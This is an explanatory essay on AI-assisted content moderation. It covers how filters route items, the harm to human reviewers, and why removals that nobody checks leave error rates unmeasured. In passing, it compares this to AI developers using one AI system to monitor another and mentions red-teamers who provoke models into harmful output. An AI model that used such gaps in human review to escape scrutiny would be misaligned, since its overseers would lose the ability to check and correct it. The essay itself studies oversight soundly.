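# What Oversight Loses When Humans Stop Seeing the Worst Outputs

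## What do automated filters remove before a person looks?

Content moderation is deciding which posts, images, videos and messages an online service allows and which it removes. In the early years of social media, people did most of this by reviewing user complaints, but there has long been too much content for them to handle. TikTok removed about 184 million videos in the first three months of 2026, according to IT-Online, a South African technology news site. That was about 0.5% of uploads, which implies about 37 billion uploads that quarter. Automated systems detected and removed 178 million of the 184 million.

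Some of the material that automated filters remove before a person looks is extreme, such as child sexual abuse, torture or credible threats. Viewing it can harm reviewers, which is a clear reason to let software handle it alone. But reviewers who looked at this material were also checking the software, learning how abusers work and keeping a sense of how bad the worst cases are. A company that stops showing it to them may lose some of this. AI developers face a similar problem, since they increasingly use one AI system to monitor another and pass only selected cases to a person. How much is lost depends on what the software removes before a person looks, which varies widely among systems described as "AI moderation".

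### How a system sorts an item

When a user uploads a photograph, a moderation system usually begins by comparing it with a list of images that people have already judged to be illegal or banned. It compares hashes, which are short digital fingerprints computed from the images. An ordinary cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so users could easily evade it. Moderation systems therefore use perceptual hashes, which change only a little when someone resizes or recompresses the image. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, introduced in 2009, and Facebook's PDQ, released in 2019, both work this way. PDQ reduces an image to 256 bits and treats two images as the same if their hashes differ in no more than about 30 bits. Matching takes little computation and is rarely wrong, but it can't detect an image until a person has judged the original and its hash has been added to the list.

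New material goes on to a classifier, a program trained on many labelled examples to score how likely an item is to break a given rule, typically on a scale from 0 to 1. The company might remove everything that scores above 0.95 on the rule against graphic violence, send everything between 0.40 and 0.95 to a reviewer, and leave the rest alone. It chooses these thresholds based on how many wrongful removals it will tolerate, how many violations it will let through and how many reviewers it will pay.

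The newest stage is review by a large language model, the kind of general-purpose system behind chatbots. The company gives the model the written rule and the item, and the model returns a decision. Language models are supposed to handle satire and changes in everyday language better than older classifiers, which often misjudge them. The model tends to sit between the classifier and the human reviewer, and it can either clear an item or find a violation in cases that would otherwise have waited for a person. TechRound, a British business site, noted in its account of Meta's integrity report for early 2025 that the company's language models were already taking apparently harmless posts out of moderation queues when their confidence was high.

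However many stages the filtering has, every item ends up in one of three groups. The removed pile holds what the filter takes down without a person looking, the review queue holds what it sends to a person, and the allowed pile holds what it lets through without a person looking. Routing is the rule that decides which group an item enters. A person may still see a removed or allowed item later if a user reports it or appeals, though perhaps not if software handles the report too.

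### A million items

An example with invented numbers makes the consequences easier to follow. Of 1,000,000 items, 10,000 violate the rules, and 500 of those are extreme. The filter sorts them like this:

| Group | Items | Violating | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed pile (no person looks) | 7,000 | 6,700 | 470 |
| Review queue (a person looks) | 10,000 | 2,500 | 25 |
| Allowed pile (no person looks) | 983,000 | 800 | 5 |
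| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 500 |

Reviewers see a quarter of all violations but only 25 of the 500 extreme items, or one in twenty, because the filter removes 94% of extreme items unaided and about 66% of the milder violations. These figures are based on the assumption that the worst material is easier for software to recognise. That seems plausible for much of it, since copies of known abuse images match a fingerprint and footage of torture rarely looks like anything else. It is less plausible for threats, which can be both serious and quietly worded. The 25 extreme items that reach a reviewer are unlikely to be a fair sample of the 500, because they are the ones the software had difficulty recognising.

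How far exposure falls depends on the comparison. If people instead confirmed everything the filter flags, they would review both the removed pile and the review queue, a total of 17,000 items, of which 495, or about one in 34, are extreme. A reviewer who gets through 400 items in a day would then see about twelve extreme ones, compared with one under the arrangement in the table. Random sampling from the whole million is a less realistic comparison, because moderation teams are not staffed to review random posts. It would expose reviewers to fewer extreme items than the queue does, about one in 2,000 rather than one in 400.

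In the table, a company hides the items its filter classifies with high confidence, regardless of severity. Extreme items disappear from view because they are easy to classify, along with 6,230 milder violations and 300 harmless items removed by mistake.

A company could instead hide the most severe items, whatever the filter's confidence. Reviewers would then not see possible torture or child abuse, even when the filter was unsure, but would still look at ordinary harassment and nudity, including many cases the software could have settled alone. No person would check the company's most severe removals. The company would also have to decide who or what will rule on the 25 doubtful extreme items.

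A further step is to remove people altogether, so that there is no queue and a model decides those 10,000 items too. This ends both the human check and the supply of new human decisions from which the next model could learn. Public debate tends to conflate these arrangements, partly because one company can use all of them at once, under different rules, and call them all AI moderation.

### Scoring the filter and the reviewer

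The example stipulates that 10,000 items violate the rules, but no real platform knows how many do. A platform can still score its filters and reviewers against ground truth in a weaker sense, the best available judgement of what an item really is. Usually, experienced people examine some items carefully, and everyone agrees to treat their answers as correct. A collection of such items, kept for testing, is called a gold set. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes a procedure of this kind, in which the company compares a new model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before the model may act on real posts.

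Prevalence is the share of items that violate a rule. In the example, it is 1% across the whole million, 25% in the review queue and 0.08% in the allowed pile. A reviewer's impression of what people post can therefore be very wrong through no fault of their own. Platforms often publish prevalence as a share of views, which gives more weight to widely seen posts.

Two reviewers can disagree for quite different reasons. One may be worse at telling violating items from harmless ones. Or they may be equally good at it, and one of them simply wants more evidence before saying "violating". Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that began with the study of radar operators, separates the two with a pair of numbers. Let H be the share of violating items that a reviewer correctly flags and F the share of harmless items that the reviewer wrongly flags. Let z convert each share into a position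 on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes roughly 1. Then

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Take a reviewer who works through the queue of 10,000, flagging 84% of the violating items and 16% of the harmless ones. Sensitivity is about 2 and the criterion is 0. The reviewer catches 2,100 violations, misses 400 and takes down 1,200 harmless items. A more cautious colleague flags 69% of the violating items and 7% of the harmless ones. Sensitivity is again about 2, but the criterion has risen to 0.5, and the colleague misses 775 violations while taking down only 525 harmless items. Retraining the colleague to recognise violations better would be beside the point. The difference lies in how much evidence each demands. (Medical papers use "sensitivity" for H alone, which is a different quantity, and one that moves whenever the criterion does.)

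Setting a filter's threshold involves the same trade-off as setting the criterion. For example, according to TechRound's account of Meta's report for early 2025, the prevalence of violent and graphic material on Facebook rose to roughly 0.09%, and Meta attributed part of the increase to tuning its filters to make fewer false takedowns.

Neither number measures severity. A reviewer might flag exactly the right items and still file a credible death threat as an ordinary insult. Reviewer calibration is how closely a reviewer's judgements of severity match the written standard over time. Engineers also call a classifier's scores well calibrated when they match the actual rate of violations, so that about 90% of items scored 0.9 break the rule. An engineer can often fix badly calibrated scores with simple arithmetic on a gold set, but a reviewer whose sense of "severe" has drifted needs to look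 at examples again. Because people label the gold set, the scores may look well calibrated against a standard that has moved if those people's judgements drift.

### Meta and TikTok in late 2026

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has for years combined automatic detection with paid human review, much of it by contractors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of them. In March 2026 Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would move to more advanced AI systems wherever they consistently outperformed its existing methods, and would rely less on outside vendors. Its examples of work "better-suited to technology" included repetitive review of graphic content and areas where adversaries keep changing their tactics, such as illicit drug sales and scams. Moving the review of graphic content to AI comes close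 to a policy of hiding the most severe items from human reviewers.

That last choice is the more surprising, because a system has the fewest past examples to learn from when a trick is new. Meta says the new systems adapt quickly to code words, slang and emoji meanings, and that in an early test one of them stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. People would still make what the company called the highest-risk decisions, including those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement. Child sexual abuse material leads to such reports, so a person at Meta should still see some of it, though probably a specialist handling a case rather than a reviewer working through a queue.

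Three months later, the Financial Times reported that language models had already replaced about half of all requests for human review at Meta, and that the company meant them to handle nine out of ten moderation tasks for certain content types by the end of the year, according to the summary in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* puts the target at above 90% for some content types. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, dropped the limit to certain content types and changed the share of tasks to a share of staff in the headline.

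In the example, Meta's plan shrinks the review queue. If a language model took half of the 10,000 queued items at random, reviewers would see 12 or 13 of the 500 extreme items instead of 25. If it took nine-tenths, they would see two or three. Real routing is not random, so the true figure for any content type could be higher or lower, and much depends on which types the plan covers.

Meta trained its models partly on human reviewers' decisions in appeals, as heise online notes, so some of the judgement the models apply came from the people now leaving the process. The Financial Times also found critics inside the company who thought the rollout was too fast and the performance measures were inadequate. Meta rejected this criticism and denied that the rollout was meant to save money for its AI investments.

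More staff spoke to the Guardian for an article of 25 November 2026, and *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) relates their accounts. One employee called the change "really a mess" and described trying to raise a problem with certain teams and finding that they no longer existed. Others said that the AI systems missed nuance, especially outside English, and wrongly took down posts, and that users now had more trouble getting such mistakes corrected. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations, and that users could still appeal.

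These accounts and Meta's figures do not really contradict each other. An average over many rules and languages can improve while results in some languages get worse, and a handful of insiders can notice that a team was disbanded but can't easily estimate an error rate. Their complaints also concern wrongful removals much more than extreme content. On extreme content, Harrison Dupré points to separate reporting by the news site Futurism, which found that Meta had left up AI-generated videos of physical child abuse and of the sexual abuse of girls and young women even after users reported them. In the example's terms, those videos belong in the allowed pile, whose five extreme items are the ones the public sees.

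Meta's staffing has moved in the same direction as its plans, though less steadily. The company cut 8,000 jobs in May 2026, some of them in its integrity teams, according to *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, a commentary from the Association for Progressive Communications, a network of digital-rights groups. Meta then called off a second wave of company-wide layoffs because its AI agents had underdelivered, Stan (2026) reported in August in *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months*. That setback concerned Meta's workforce in general, so it is weak evidence about how well the moderation models perform.

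TikTok's published counts show the shift more directly. In the last quarter of 2025, automated systems detected and took down 152.6 million of the 175.3 million videos TikTok removed, or 87%, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. The share was 97% in the next quarter and stayed above 97% in the second quarter of 2026, when TikTok removed more than 188 million videos, as Elton (2026) reports in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*. Removals outside the automated count fell from 22.7 million in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.0 million in the first quarter of 2026. A drop this abrupt may partly reflect a change in what TikTok counts as automated. The totals also combine removals under all of TikTok's rules, so they cannot show what share of extreme content a person still sees.

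TikTok's job cuts are harder to interpret than its removal counts. The company put more than 400 jobs at risk in London in 2025, and Nation.Cymru's *TikTok fails to ease MPs’ concerns over AI moderation* (2025) reports that a parliamentary committee found it had not shown that the move to AI would avoid putting users at greater risk. About 400 London moderators had lost their jobs by January 2026, when TechRepublic's *Sacked TikTok UK Staff Launch Legal Action Over Union Vote Timing* (2026) covered their claim that TikTok had dismissed them to stop them forming a union. On 1 July 2026, TikTok put 667 posts at risk in Dublin, its European base, though new roles would reduce the net loss to about 300, according to The Irish Times' *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (2026).

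The Dublin posts included specialists in child sexual abuse material, grooming, violent extremism and self-harm, according to an open letter from the local technology workers' union that Israel (2026) quotes in *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa*. TikTok described the plan differently, as a move away from "legacy frontline tasks" towards specialist roles that call for judgement, in a statement carried by Net Influencer, a trade publication. The company also planned to move quality assurance, the checking of other people's decisions, to hubs elsewhere, according to the Irish Examiner's *Loss of up to 300 Irish jobs at TikTok*. The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026) noted that TikTok did not attribute that summer's layoffs to AI moderation. When a moderator's job moves from Dublin to a cheaper city, the new moderator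 may see just as much extreme content as the last one did, so job losses alone are weak evidence of what people have stopped seeing.

The most direct figure comes from TikTok, which said in its report for the second quarter of 2025 that its moderators' exposure to graphic content had fallen by 76%, according to Pulse Kenya (2025). The company presented this as a benefit of combining AI tools with human reviewers.

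## What does viewing extreme content cost the people who review it?

The fall in exposure that TikTok reported is welcome because reviewing extreme content makes some people ill. Since 2013, the diagnostic manual that American psychiatrists use has counted repeated viewing of traumatic material as a possible cause of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), but only for people who view it for work. People with PTSD have unwanted memories of what they saw, avoid things that remind them of it and often become anxious or low.

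The case for letting software handle this material is strongest for copies. A person has already judged the original, so showing a copy to another reviewer would rarely change the decision, could harm the reviewer and would let one more stranger see the victim. Human review is more useful for new material, so it matters how much viewing it harms reviewers and whether there is a less harmful way to review it.

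Moderators sued companies over psychological harm before researchers had measured it well. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a class action in which American moderators accused it of failing to protect them from psychological injury. More than 10,000 current and former moderators could claim at least $1,000 each, and more if they had a diagnosis. The case ended without a ruling on what had caused the injuries. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, mention a Spanish case in which the court found that a moderator's mental illness came from the work.

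In Kenya, a psychiatrist diagnosed PTSD in more than 140 former Facebook moderators who were suing Meta and its local contractor. The diagnoses became public in December 2024, three months after Kenya's Court of Appeal allowed the case against Meta to go ahead. No court had yet ruled on the claims themselves. People who join a lawsuit are likely to be among the worst affected, so these diagnoses can't show how common PTSD is among moderators in general.

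### Trauma symptoms and distress

In *I've Seen Enough* (2025), Gauthier, Ali and colleagues surveyed 166 moderators recruited in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines, who spent an average of three hours a day on distressing material. About 26% scored above the questionnaire's cut-off for probable PTSD, and nearly half scored above the cut-off for probable depression. The moderators reported an average of about 13 unwanted memories of things they had seen at work in the previous two weeks. The survey had no comparison group.

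A smaller American study did have a comparison group, and it suggests that the questionnaire overstates how many moderators have PTSD. Trained interviewers assessed 19 moderators in the Seattle area and 26 people there who did technical support or labelled ordinary data. By questionnaire, 26% of the moderators and 15% of the comparison group had probable PTSD, a difference too small to mean much in groups this size. In the interviews, only one moderator and nobody in the comparison group met the full criteria for current PTSD. The moderators had more symptoms on average, though at a mild level.

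The interviewers also found a current mood disorder in three moderators and in nobody from the comparison group. Gauthier and colleagues report this as roughly an eightfold risk, but that estimate depends on three people and could easily be far off. Eleven of the 19 moderators had ever had major depression, compared with seven of the 26 people in the comparison group. Nobody had assessed the moderators before they took the job, so some of their episodes may have come earlier. Three months later, the two groups no longer differed in depression.

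Daily hours of exposure did not predict symptoms in either sample. However, most participants spent no more than about four hours a day on distressing material, probably because their employers capped it, so these results can't show how six or eight hours would affect reviewers.

Spence and DeMarco found a clearer link between exposure and distress. They surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at an international company, and about a quarter had moderate or severe distress. Moderators who saw distressing content daily scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly, who scored almost the same as those who saw it less often. If exposure caused these differences, most of the benefit of reducing it would come from making it less than daily. In the earlier example of a million items, filtering cuts a reviewer's exposure from twelve extreme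 items a day to one, which is still daily exposure.

The most reassuring results come from TaskUs, an outsourcing company that employs moderators. In *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025) followed 311 of its staff whose work included highly graphic material and who could attend resilience training during paid hours. They measured secondary traumatic stress, meaning trauma symptoms from contact with other people's suffering, on a scale from 10 to 50. The average was 21.1 in the first three months of employment, 21.5 after five to ten months and 21.2 after 11 to 16 months, all in the scale's low range. Burnout rose slightly, and moderators' satisfaction from helping people fell slightly.

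This evidence has limits. The researchers all worked for TaskUs, they had no comparison group without the training, and the company screens recruits for their ability to cope. Only 131 of the 311 moderators remained in the data at the end. Those 131 had started with somewhat lower trauma scores than the full group (20.2 against 21.1), so some of the people who found the work hardest may have left or stopped answering.

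The evidence suggests that many moderators are distressed and a minority are seriously unwell, but it is still unclear how much of this comes from the content. *Wellbeing-Centered UX* (2025) notes that long-term studies of moderators are limited and draws on research on emergency dispatchers, journalists and social workers, who also have a higher risk of trauma symptoms. Working conditions also play a part. In both of the samples that Gauthier and colleagues studied, moderators who thought worse of their workplace culture were more depressed. Employers could probably reduce some of the harm without hiding any content.

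### Does heavy exposure damage judgement?

People who worry about hiding extreme content assume that reviewers who see it judge better than those who don't. If heavy exposure damages judgement, that assumption could be wrong, and filtering might improve oversight as well as protect people.

This could happen in several ways. Numbness might disrupt a reviewer's calibration, and fatigue might lower sensitivity. A reviewer who has come to share the views in the posts might apply a higher criterion to that kind of content and miss more of it, while judging everything else as before.

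Some evidence suggests that moderators become numb, but most of it is about how they feel, and a moderator could feel detached and still apply the rules correctly. Spence and DeMarco cite earlier research in which moderators described cynicism, desensitisation and detachment. *Awe Versus Aww* (2022) tested whether pleasant pictures during breaks would reduce moderators' stress. Those with more than two years' experience reported higher stress, according to Savio and colleagues, and the suggested explanation was compassion fatigue, a reduced ability to empathise after long exposure.

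People who review extreme content tire quickly. In *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 80 Korean speakers each moderated 100 comments, half of them hate speech, for a fictional news site. Some participants saw the comments as written, and others saw versions that hid the target of the abuse or softened the insults. People in every group felt much worse and more tired afterwards, although those who saw the original comments took only about 18 minutes on average. *HateBuffer* does not report whether accuracy fell as people tired.

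Some participants also worried about absorbing the opinions they read. One, who had seen the original comments, began to wonder whether some baseball players had really done something wrong. More seriously, the journalist Casey Newton reported in The Verge in 2019 that some moderators at a Facebook contractor in Phoenix had begun to believe the conspiracy theories they reviewed. These accounts are anecdotal, and there seem to be no experiments that measure moderators' beliefs before and after months of exposure.

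In *HateBuffer*, people who saw hateful comments as written rated them as more severe than people who saw gentler versions did, which complicates the argument for less exposure. In the short run, direct exposure seems to keep people sensitive to severity, or at least softening the comments makes them seem milder. Years of exposure could have the opposite effect. The surveys of moderators' health don't show whether it does, because they did not also score those moderators' decisions. Even if numbing turns out to be common, it would be a reason to limit how much extreme content each reviewer sees, rather than to show them none.

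### Gentler ways of viewing

When people have to review extreme images, a company can blur them. Das, Dang and Lease (2020), in *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, tested this with online workers, who each sorted nine images into categories such as sexual, graphic or safe. A medium blur that workers could not remove lowered accuracy by 11.5 percentage points, and a strong one lowered it by 26.9 points. Other workers saw strongly blurred images but could clear a small patch by moving the mouse over it. They were as accurate as workers who saw unblurred images, and they took no longer. Only 18% of them said such work would leave them emotionally drained, compared with 40% of those who saw unblurred images.

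A small difference in design removed this benefit. When workers had to click to clear each patch, 51% said the work would drain them. All these answers are guesses about a job from people who had done the task for about 15 minutes. The images were mostly clear examples of their category, whereas a real queue contains many borderline ones. Blurring hides faces, small text and signs of a person's age until the reviewer uncovers them, and a reviewer who doesn't know where to look may never uncover the detail that matters.

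Greyscale hides less than blurring. It mainly removes colour, which helps a reviewer tell blood from mud or oil. Das and colleagues describe a test with Google's own moderators in which greyscale improved the moderators' mood and they still caught the most violent images, while blurring irritated them. In later experiments with simulated moderation, greyscale and fixed blur did not reduce anxiety, low mood or unwanted memories, even among people who had chosen to use them. Most people preferred the ordinary images, often because they wanted to judge accurately.

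These findings don't rule out every kind of blurring, because reviewers have less control over a fixed blur than over one they can lift. They do suggest that people imagine some of what a blur hides. Mental distancing may not work any better. In *No evidence of protection*, McDonough asked people doing a moderation task to imagine bulletproof glass between themselves and the screen, and found no effect on their anxiety, mood or unwanted memories.

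Text needs a different approach, because the harm lies in the meaning of the words. In the *HateBuffer* experiment, accuracy was 79% for people who read the original comments, 75% when the software hid the target and 80% when it softened the insults. With only 20 people in each group, these differences could be due to chance, and the experiment could have missed a real loss of a few points. Softening the insults raised the average time from 18 minutes to 26, because people had to work out what the writer meant. Neither change improved mood or reduced fatigue, although 75% of those who read softened insults believed the change had protected them.

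Hiding the target sometimes hid the violation too. If a comment calls a group by a slur and the software covers the slur, the rest may look like ordinary criticism. Park and colleagues let another group of participants click to see the original words. These participants caught the largest share of hateful comments, 71% against 62% for people who saw everything from the start, though this difference could again be chance. Yet they still rated the comments as less severe. A company that uses softened text could therefore remove the right comments but misjudge how severe they are, which would matter if it uses severity ratings to decide which threats to report to the police.

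The evidence on muting sound is weaker. Facebook gave moderators controls to mute audio in 2019, as Das and colleagues note, but there seems to be no published experiment on muting alone. Muting would spare reviewers the screams in a torture video, but it would also remove speech, which can show whether a scene is staged, where it took place or what someone is threatening to do.

A language model could instead describe an image in words, and the reviewer would open it only if the description left doubt. This would probably be the gentlest option, though it too appears to lack a direct test on extreme content. Unlike blurring, it would replace the original evidence with a description that repeats the model's mistakes. If a model mistakes a teenager for an adult when classifying an image, it may well describe an adult, and a reviewer who reads only the description would confirm the error.

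### Shorter hours, rotation and specialist teams

A company can also leave the content as it is and change who sees it and for how long. Gauthier and colleagues recommend daily limits and periods of other work, but tested neither. Most of their participants already had fairly short exposure, so their data can't show whether the limits kept symptoms down.

Rotation spreads the same content over more people, so it reduces total harm only if a person's last few hours of exposure do more damage than the first few. Spence and DeMarco's results suggest that they might. If 10 people out of 50 saw distressing content every day and the other 40 rarely saw any, the differences in that survey imply that the ten would have about 47 extra points of distress between them. If all 50 took turns, each seeing such content once a week, the extra distress for the whole group would be about 10 points. This calculation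 assumes that exposure caused the differences, which a single survey can't establish. The survey also did not separate weekly exposure from monthly.

A small specialist team instead concentrates the exposure in a few people. This makes more sense if people differ a lot in how well they cope and an employer can tell in advance who will cope well. TaskUs tries to predict this with a screening test. Its moderators' steady trauma scores could mean that the screening works, that the training works, or that the most distressed people leave. Specialists get more practice than people who see severe cases once a week, so a company choosing between the two approaches may have to weigh distress against skill.

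### Do filters spare people?

Filters almost certainly reduce the total amount of extreme content that people see, but it is harder to tell by how much from the figures companies publish. In The Star's *AI is replacing online moderators, but it's bad at the job*, a Bloomberg report based on interviews with 13 moderators, TikTok says its moderators removed 60% fewer videos under its policy on shocking and graphic content as its technology took on more of them. That figure counts only removals, so it may leave out violent videos that moderators watch to label for a training set.

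Labelling can require closer attention than moderation. A moderator of African TikTok videos, whom the article calls Kevin, described answering questions about a fight in which one person hit another with a weapon. The questions included whether the hand came down at a particular speed, whether the victim seemed badly injured and whether blood splashed. Kevin's colleagues often reviewed the same video, which Kevin took as a sign that the company was using their answers to train its AI. If so, several people studied a video that one person might otherwise have removed after a few seconds.

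Testing also exposes people to extreme content. Someone has to label the gold set, and the experienced reviewers who help Meta test new models must view the items. AI companies also employ red-teamers, who deliberately provoke a model into producing harmful material. *When Testing AI Tests Us* describes how they document what they saw and how harmful it could be, then start again. Testing involves far fewer viewings than checking every removal on a large platform would, but the people who do it may still see a great deal of extreme content.

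The items left in the review queue may also be harder to look at. TikTok told Bloomberg that its human moderators now concentrate on "context-heavy" cases. A reviewer can judge an obvious beheading video at a glance, but may have to pause, rewind and zoom in on an ambiguous one to find out what happened. Even so, in the earlier example, where exposure falls from twelve extreme items a day to one, the remaining item would have to be about twelve times as harmful as each of the original twelve to cancel out the benefit.

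The benefit is less certain when the company cuts staff at the same time. Suppose a language model takes over most of the example's 10,000-item review queue, and people review only the 1,000 items that are hardest for the model, including 10 of the 25 extreme ones. The company cuts its reviewers in proportion, so each still handles 400 items a day. The reviewers see fewer extreme items in total, but each remaining reviewer sees about four a day instead of one. A company that limits only reviewers' hours could miss this change, so it would also need to count the extreme items each reviewer sees.

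## What can no longer be measured when nobody checks what was removed?

A company that lets its filter remove 7,000 items without human review knows how many items it removed but not how many removals were mistakes. In the example of a million items, 300 of the 7,000 were harmless, an error rate of 4.3%. A real company would have to look at removed items to find this rate. It can't use its reviewers' daily decisions because they concern different items.

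### Labels that depend on an earlier decision

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with bail. A court may want to know whether software is better than judges at predicting which defendants will miss their court date. It can check the software's predictions only for defendants whom judges released, because those kept in jail had no chance to miss theirs. The released defendants also aren't a random sample, since the judges chose them.

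*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same difficulty at a microlending company. The company could check whether borrowers had repaid loans that a loan officer approved but the software would have refused. It had no repayment records for applications that the officer refused but the software would have approved, because those loans were never made.

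In moderation, the filter takes the place of the judge or loan officer, and people label only what it sends them. Suppose a company tests a new model that would restore 500 of the 7,000 removed items. On those items, the new model could make anywhere from 500 fewer mistakes than the old filter, if all are harmless, to 500 more, if all break the rules. Without further checks, as D'Amour explains, the data can't narrow that range, which widens with the number of removed items the new model would restore.

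Statisticians can sometimes get an exact estimate instead of a range. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives exact estimates under two conditions. The recorded information must account for which cases got a label, and every kind of case must have had some chance of getting one. Judges may violate the first condition because they notice things in court that nobody writes down. A filter that routes items purely by score meets the first condition but violates the second, because items scoring above the removal threshold never reach a reviewer.

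A platform has an advantage over a court because a company that keeps copies of removed items can review them, while nobody can find out what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Reviewing even a sample would help.

### What the review queue can show

Only the first of these error rates can come from the review queue alone:

| Measure | Value in the example | What people would have to check |
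|---|---|---|
| Share of queued items that violate | 25% (2,500 of 10,000) | Review queue |
| Share of automatic removals that are wrong | 4.3% (300 of 7,000) | Removed pile |
| Share of allowed items that violate | 0.08% (800 of 983,000) | Allowed pile |
| Share of all violations that the filter removes unaided | 67% (6,700 of 10,000) | All three groups |
| Share of all harmless items that the filter removes | 0.03% (300 of 990,000) | All three groups |

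The company can still use the queue to make an educated guess about the removed items. If 90% of the items scoring just below the removal threshold break the rules, the company might infer that fewer than 10% of its removals are wrong. This assumes that mistakes keep getting rarer as scores rise. But if someone adds a harmless news photograph to a list of banned images, the filter will give every exact copy its highest score and remove it by mistake.

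The measures that platforms usually publish leave the same gap. *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks*, by Halevy, Canton-Ferrer and colleagues at Facebook (2020), describes several of them. Facebook estimates prevalence by labelling a sample of content that people have seen, which excludes anything the filter removed before anyone saw it. Prevalence can therefore measure missed violations but not wrongful removals. Halevy and colleagues say it doesn't work even for missed violations when the problem is severe but rare, as with some threats to child safety. They describe a substitute, the share of enforcement actions that began with an AI flag, which measures how much work the software starts and not whether it was right.

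Another common measure is the proactive rate, the share of violating content that software found before users reported it. Mark Zuckerberg told Congress that Facebook removed 94% of the hate speech it found, while the company's researchers estimated that it removed less than 5% of all hate speech, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021). Both figures could be true, because the proactive rate leaves out violations that nobody found. Wrongful automatic removals can also raise the rate, because a company that never checks them will count them as violations its software found first.

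The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report indicators of the accuracy of their automated moderation, but Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, point out that it specifies neither the measure nor the ground truth. A filter that removed nothing from the example's million items would be 99% accurate, because 99% of them are harmless. Wei and colleagues recommend reporting precision, the share of removals that are correct, and recall, the share of violations that get removed. In the example, the filter's unaided removals have a precision of 95.7% and a recall of 67%.

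### The same problem in medicine

Doctors have long dealt with a version of this problem, which they call verification bias. They usually offer a biopsy to men who score high on the PSA blood test for prostate cancer but not to men who score low, so they learn little about the cancers the test misses.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, and five of those have cancer. Counting only people who had biopsies, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But if the people who had biopsies are typical of their groups, about 67 people with abnormal scans and 50 with normal scans have cancer, so the scan detected about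 57% of cases.

The correction is fragile because it depends on a few people. If the 40 biopsies had found two cancers, the corrected figure would have been 77%. If they had found one, it would have been 87%.

A large prostate cancer trial avoided the problem by offering every participant a biopsy at the end, whatever his test results. According to *Getting It Right*, more than half of the men found to have cancer in the placebo group had had normal PSA tests and physical examinations throughout the trial. Some of these cancers might never have caused harm, so the tests didn't necessarily miss that many dangerous ones. But doctors could not have learned how many men with cancer had normal results by biopsying only those with abnormal ones.

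Most of medicine's unchecked cases are people who tested negative, so they resemble the allowed outputs. The removed outputs are at the other end of the scale. Leaving them unchecked is like operating on everyone with a very high PSA score and never examining the tissue. The same arithmetic applies, but the missing number is false alarms instead of missed cases.

Researchers sometimes use a weaker check for patients who don't get the best test. In a study of blood clots in the lungs, only 57 of 131 patients with normal or near-normal scans had the definitive test, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*. For the other 74, the researchers relied on the absence of later evidence of a clot. A platform does something similar when it assumes a removal was correct because nobody appealed.

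### Appeals as a measure of mistakes

Suppose that users appeal one in ten of the 300 wrongful removals and win every appeal. The company restores 30 items and sees an error rate of 30 in 7,000, or 0.43%, a tenth of the true rate. If the company made appealing easier and users appealed twice as many of these removals, the visible rate would double even though the filter had not changed.

A company could instead report the share of appeals that succeed. If 2% of the users whose 6,700 items did break the rules also appeal, there will be 164 appeals in all, and 18% will succeed, which is more than four times the true error rate. Neither figure is a good estimate of how often the filter is wrong.

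Appeals also give a distorted picture of which mistakes the filter makes. A user whose account the company has deleted may have no easy way to appeal. Someone who filmed police violence may be afraid to draw attention to their account, and a parent wrongly accused of sharing child abuse images may fear the police. A witness who uploaded war footage may since have died. If 200 of the 300 wrongful removals are ordinary photographs and 100 are war footage, the company might receive 25 successful appeals about the photographs and five about the footage. War footage would then account for a third of the mistakes but only a sixth of the successful appeals, and a company that used appeals to decide what to fix would give war footage too little attention.

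Some of these users are real. MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021), an Associated Press report, describes scores of Palestinian journalists whose accounts Facebook deleted and archives of the Syrian civil war that disappeared.

### The leaked figure on terrorist content

That report drew on internal documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager. MPR News reports that, according to one of these documents, moderators flagged inoffensive Arabic posts as terrorist content 77% of the time. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026), published by the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), instead attributes the errors in Facebook's terrorism detection to its algorithms.

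It is also unclear what the 77% is a share of. Taken literally, it would mean that Facebook flagged most harmless Arabic posts as terrorism, which is hard to believe. More likely, 77% of some group of flagged or removed posts were inoffensive. In the example, the first reading would mean about 762,000 wrongful flags, and the second would mean about 5,400 if the group is the removed posts.

On either reading, Facebook could have learnt the figure only by checking decisions it had already made. According to the documents, nearly half of the Arabic takedowns that users appealed were also errors. The two figures probably cover different posts, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much appeals understate the problem. Both are worrying, and the public learnt of them through a leak.

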